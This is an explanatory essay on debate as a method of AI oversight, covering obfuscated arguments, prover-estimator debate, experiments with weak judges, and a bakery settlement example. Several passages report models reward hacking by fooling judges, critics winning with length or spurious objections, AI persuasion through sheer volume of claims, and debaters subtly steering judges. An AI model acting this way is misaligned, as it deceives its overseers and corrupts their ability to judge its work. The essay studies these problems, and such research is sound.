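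The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, whereas amplification would combine the answers to all such subquestions. If each question splits into ten for five levels, there are 100,000 questions at the bottom. A debate follows one branch at each level, so it reaches only one of them. If both debaters are good, the judge can treat this path as evidence about the whole tree, because either debater would have taken her down a different branch if that had helped its case.

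Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures must be wrong. Bob, her opponent, points to a wrong one, and she has to do the same for that half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

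To see how far debate could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program. They showed that with perfect debaters and enough rounds, this judge could settle any question in a very large class called PSPACE. One such question is who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. They call the result an analogy because the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

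Their one experiment was much simpler. A classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time, but 88.9% of the time when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal.

Debate needn't take much of people's time. A reward model can learn to predict the verdicts, and the finished system can answer questions without debating, because training should have taught it to give answers that would hold up in a debate. The debaters can also argue about a bill too long for anyone to read, by showing the judge only the clauses in dispute.

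### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and thought it might seriously limit amplification as well as debate.

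Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly find out with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range but can't tell which. If he picks a range that contains no factor, he loses, even though he was right that the number isn't prime.

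If the judge rejected every argument that Bob says has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat sound arguments too. A 2024 protocol instead requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version may be impossibly long even when the AI's own version is short.

### Putting probabilities on the pieces

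In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of his error. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something that a person can judge.

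Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of these figures is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so she gains nothing on average. Bob can also say that there is no chance that all ten are true. Alice therefore can't benefit from hiding the flaw.

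The method works less well for some honest arguments. Suppose Alice needs all ten subclaims, and all ten are true. Bob can be only slightly wrong about each one, giving it a 90% chance, and still put the chance of her conclusion at zero by claiming that one of the ten must be false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. For an argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion.

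The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ at each level so an honest Alice can win back what she loses to Bob's exaggerated doubts. But her guaranteed average winnings are only 1/ρ^(*d*+1) of the stakes in the final round, where *d* is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Training on such a weak signal could be hard.

The guarantee that honest arguments win also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and can find a way of splitting the claim that isn't too sensitive. If she can't, the method should reject her argument even if it is true, which makes the method less useful but keeps it safe. Bob's computing needs rise steeply with the number of subclaims at each step. The bound includes a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so real debates would have to use fewer. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the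 original proof defined sensitivity.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses, or disputes one of the subclaims. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she cites must then fail to support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she had cited 50 papers out of 99, he might have to check all 50, because a single mistake would change the majority.

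With three levels and a 1 in 4 chance at each, one debate exposes a false claim only 1 time in 64, so exposing it with 99% probability would take about 290 debates. That is still far fewer than the number of questions at the bottom of the full tree, which would be almost a million with 99 subclaims at each step.

Each debater's best strategy in this protocol is to be honest and follow the rules, whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgement as a black box.

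They also argue that people should distrust any argument that combines many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is slightly off. That seems right for a review of scientific studies, but it is a harsher rule for lawmaking, where the case for a policy often depends on several claims all being true. For example, a rent cap may help tenants only if landlords keep letting their flats, builders keep building and the city enforces the limit, and none of these is certain.

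### Training against a critic

Earlier studies in which people judged debates had mixed results. In 2022 experiments, short debates about reading passages didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In a 2023 study, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. The newest experiments use AI judges that are weaker than the debaters, on tasks with known answers.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked judges to decide whether a stronger model's answer was right. In the baseline, the model gave an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also argued for its own view of whether the answer was right or wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The researchers scored the judges out of 100, giving equal weight to how well they recognised right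 answers and wrong ones.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might supply an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could trace the program on that input. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was there to summarise.

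Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This doesn't quite fit the original proposal, in which a long exchange narrows the dispute, but these judges could already see the whole problem and answer, so there was less to narrow down. Elasky and colleagues compared only five pairs, and they call it an untested hypothesis that the same conditions would matter in fuzzier fields.

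That experiment measured how accurate the verdicts were but didn't train anything on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdict serves as the reward. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure progress.

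Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the model's accuracy held up through many more rounds of training.

The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than this small gain, because on a task without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

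Debate training led to its own form of reward hacking. In early tests, the critic learned to write much longer messages and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words, though a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. They think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by another team, in which the trained model became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

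Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgements among the tasks that most need such oversight, but their experiment doesn't show that debate works for these judgements. A mathematical answer is right or wrong whatever the judge thinks, so a false objection has a fault that someone can point out. An objection that a tax is unfair may have no such fault, and a critic could win with it only because the judge shares the values behind it.

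### How good the judge has to be

The theory behind debate mostly treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person who questions a single model and sometimes makes mistakes checking its answers. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the person does each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim passes all ten of ten checks only about 60% of the time, even if the model answers every question well.

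Mistakes can also multiply in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory assumes the debaters already know what will convince the judge. In their model, the debaters must learn this from her verdicts, which is realistic for a judge who can't fully state her standards. For some problems, if the debaters would make at most 10 mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, 20 wrong verdicts can lead to on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of extra mistakes can stay much closer to the number of wrong labels.

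Lechner and colleagues also found cases where two debaters learn the judge's standard after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but can't learn it at all if they compete. Presumably this is because a debater that only tries to win gains little by choosing arguments that would reveal the standard. Developers might therefore do better to have the systems cooperate until they have learned the judge's standard, and then compete.

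Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that debate amplifies the judge's qualities, good or bad. Debate can correct a biased judge who is willing to change her mind when someone points out the bias, but if she enjoys hearing her biases confirmed, the debaters will learn to confirm them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works when the judge's ability is above some threshold and makes things worse when it is below, though they say this is only an intuition. They call for experiments in which people play the debaters, so that researchers can study judges without waiting for better AI.

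Recent evidence on persuasion is worrying. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change online volunteers' minds about British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further.

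The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

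These conversations had no opponent to point out the false claims, so they don't test debate. But they do show that a human judge can't be expected to catch false claims herself and may be swayed by whichever side makes more of them. They also give another reason to limit the length of arguments. Much of the effect wore off within five to ten months, but that wouldn't help in training, because the system would already have learned from the verdict.

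Debaters may be able to steer a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses an earlier protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that are too far off. A report can be slightly skewed and still pass. If the debater skews its reports consistently, the transcript can convey more and more about some other matter as the rounds go on, while the verdict stays correct. For instance, in a debate about whether a bill is lawful, a debater could choose evidence that also makes the minister behind the bill look competent.

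As a remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent check for a persistent lean across several rounds. Their result concerns the information in a transcript, and they didn't measure how that information affects human judges. Still, a mediator or legislator has to weigh many considerations at once, so an impression left by one debate could affect her next decision.

### A debate about damp flour

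The bakery in the earlier example refuses to pay for flour that it says arrived damp. The supplier has billed it £5,000 for 100 sacks, and a model proposes that the baker pay £3,000. Alice argues that this is fair to the baker, and Bob argues that it isn't.

Bob might first object that the baker would be paying for flour she had to throw away. Alice answers that £3,000 covers only the 60 sacks she used. Bob says that she used only 40, and Alice produces a receipt from the waste collector for 40 discarded sacks, which leaves 60. The judge can reject Bob's objection by reading one number, without a theory of fairness.

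Bob could choose a better objection. The baker also lost £1,200 in sales, and Bob says the supplier should cover this because the flour was damp when it arrived. Alice blames the baker's storeroom. They can show the judge the delivery note, which the baker signed without complaint, and the condition of the other flour in the storeroom. The judge can check both facts, but nobody measured how damp the flour was on arrival, so she has to estimate how likely it is that the supplier was at fault. No later event will show whether she was right. Prover-estimator debate would at least let the debaters express this uncertainty as a probability.

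Now suppose both sides accept that either party is equally likely to be at fault. The ruined flour was worth £2,000, so the total loss is £3,200. Alice points out that under the settlement the supplier bears £2,000 and the baker only £1,200, which is better for the baker than an even split. Bob replies that an even split is the wrong standard, because the supplier is a large company that would hardly notice the money, and the baker may have to let someone go. The judge could check both parties' accounts, but she could not determine from any facts about their finances whether the party that can better afford a loss should bear more of it.

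Trained debaters would learn which of these arguments works on their judge. If the judge thinks that ability to pay matters, Bob will raise it immediately and Alice's receipts won't help her, but a judge who disagrees would reward Alice. The two judges would train models with different ideas of fairness, and neither model would have made a mistake that debate could reveal. Using many judges would only favour the view that most of them hold. Mediators trained on approval have the same problem with minorities.

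Irving and Askell expected some disagreements about values to remain even if people had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. They suggested that an AI system should in that case choose an action that is reasonable on either view, return the question to people, or do nothing. The first option could improve the settlement. If the supplier also gave the baker £1,200 of credit towards future orders, both judges might call the deal fair to her, but the supplier could reasonably ask whether it was fair to him. Doing nothing is a poor fallback here because it leaves the supplier unpaid. In lawmaking, it keeps the current law, which may be what one side wants.

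Debate could still help by separating disagreements about facts, estimates and values. Developers could have the judge record which kind each debate came down to, and train the AI only on her verdicts about facts. The baker and the supplier could then settle their disagreement about values themselves, with a clearer idea of what they disagreed about.

### When the best reason is a hunch

Suppose the settlement contains a phrase that is deliberately vague so that the baker will sign. Bob can easily attack it as unclear. Alice may have learned from thousands of settlements that vagueness helps in cases like this, but if she can't say what makes this case similar, she has nothing to show the judge. Debate would then reward Bob for the better explanation, even though Alice was right. Debate handles tacit skill in the judge more easily, because the judge can prefer one argument without saying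 why.

Debaters can sometimes demonstrate what they can't explain. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where a novice can't tell whether an expert's move was good. But if two experts play on from that position, the novice can count the score at the end. This is the closest debate comes to drawing on skill that experts can't put into words, but it requires a game that they can finish.

The search for loopholes in lawmaking works similarly. A critic can play a company that wants to avoid a new rule and show the judge exactly how it would, so the judge doesn't need to be able to find the loophole herself.

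In a negotiation, the debaters could test both conceding now and waiting against a simulated buyer. The result would be only as good as the simulation, and if the simulation is good, developers could train on its payoffs without a debate. Debate is more useful when the judge has a record of the real conversation. One debater can then point out that three apparent signs of a bluff all come from the same remark. Assistants who each saw only a fragment of the conversation would miss this. But the judge still has to sense whether the buyer was annoyed.

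Short-range forecasts can be scored against the outcome, so they don't need a judge. For a forecast about 2060, the debaters can check each other's statistics and historical comparisons, and may expose a bad argument. But Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate about a pension system in 2060 would end in claims about how voters not yet born will respond to higher taxes, and the judge would reward the debater whose claim seemed more plausible.
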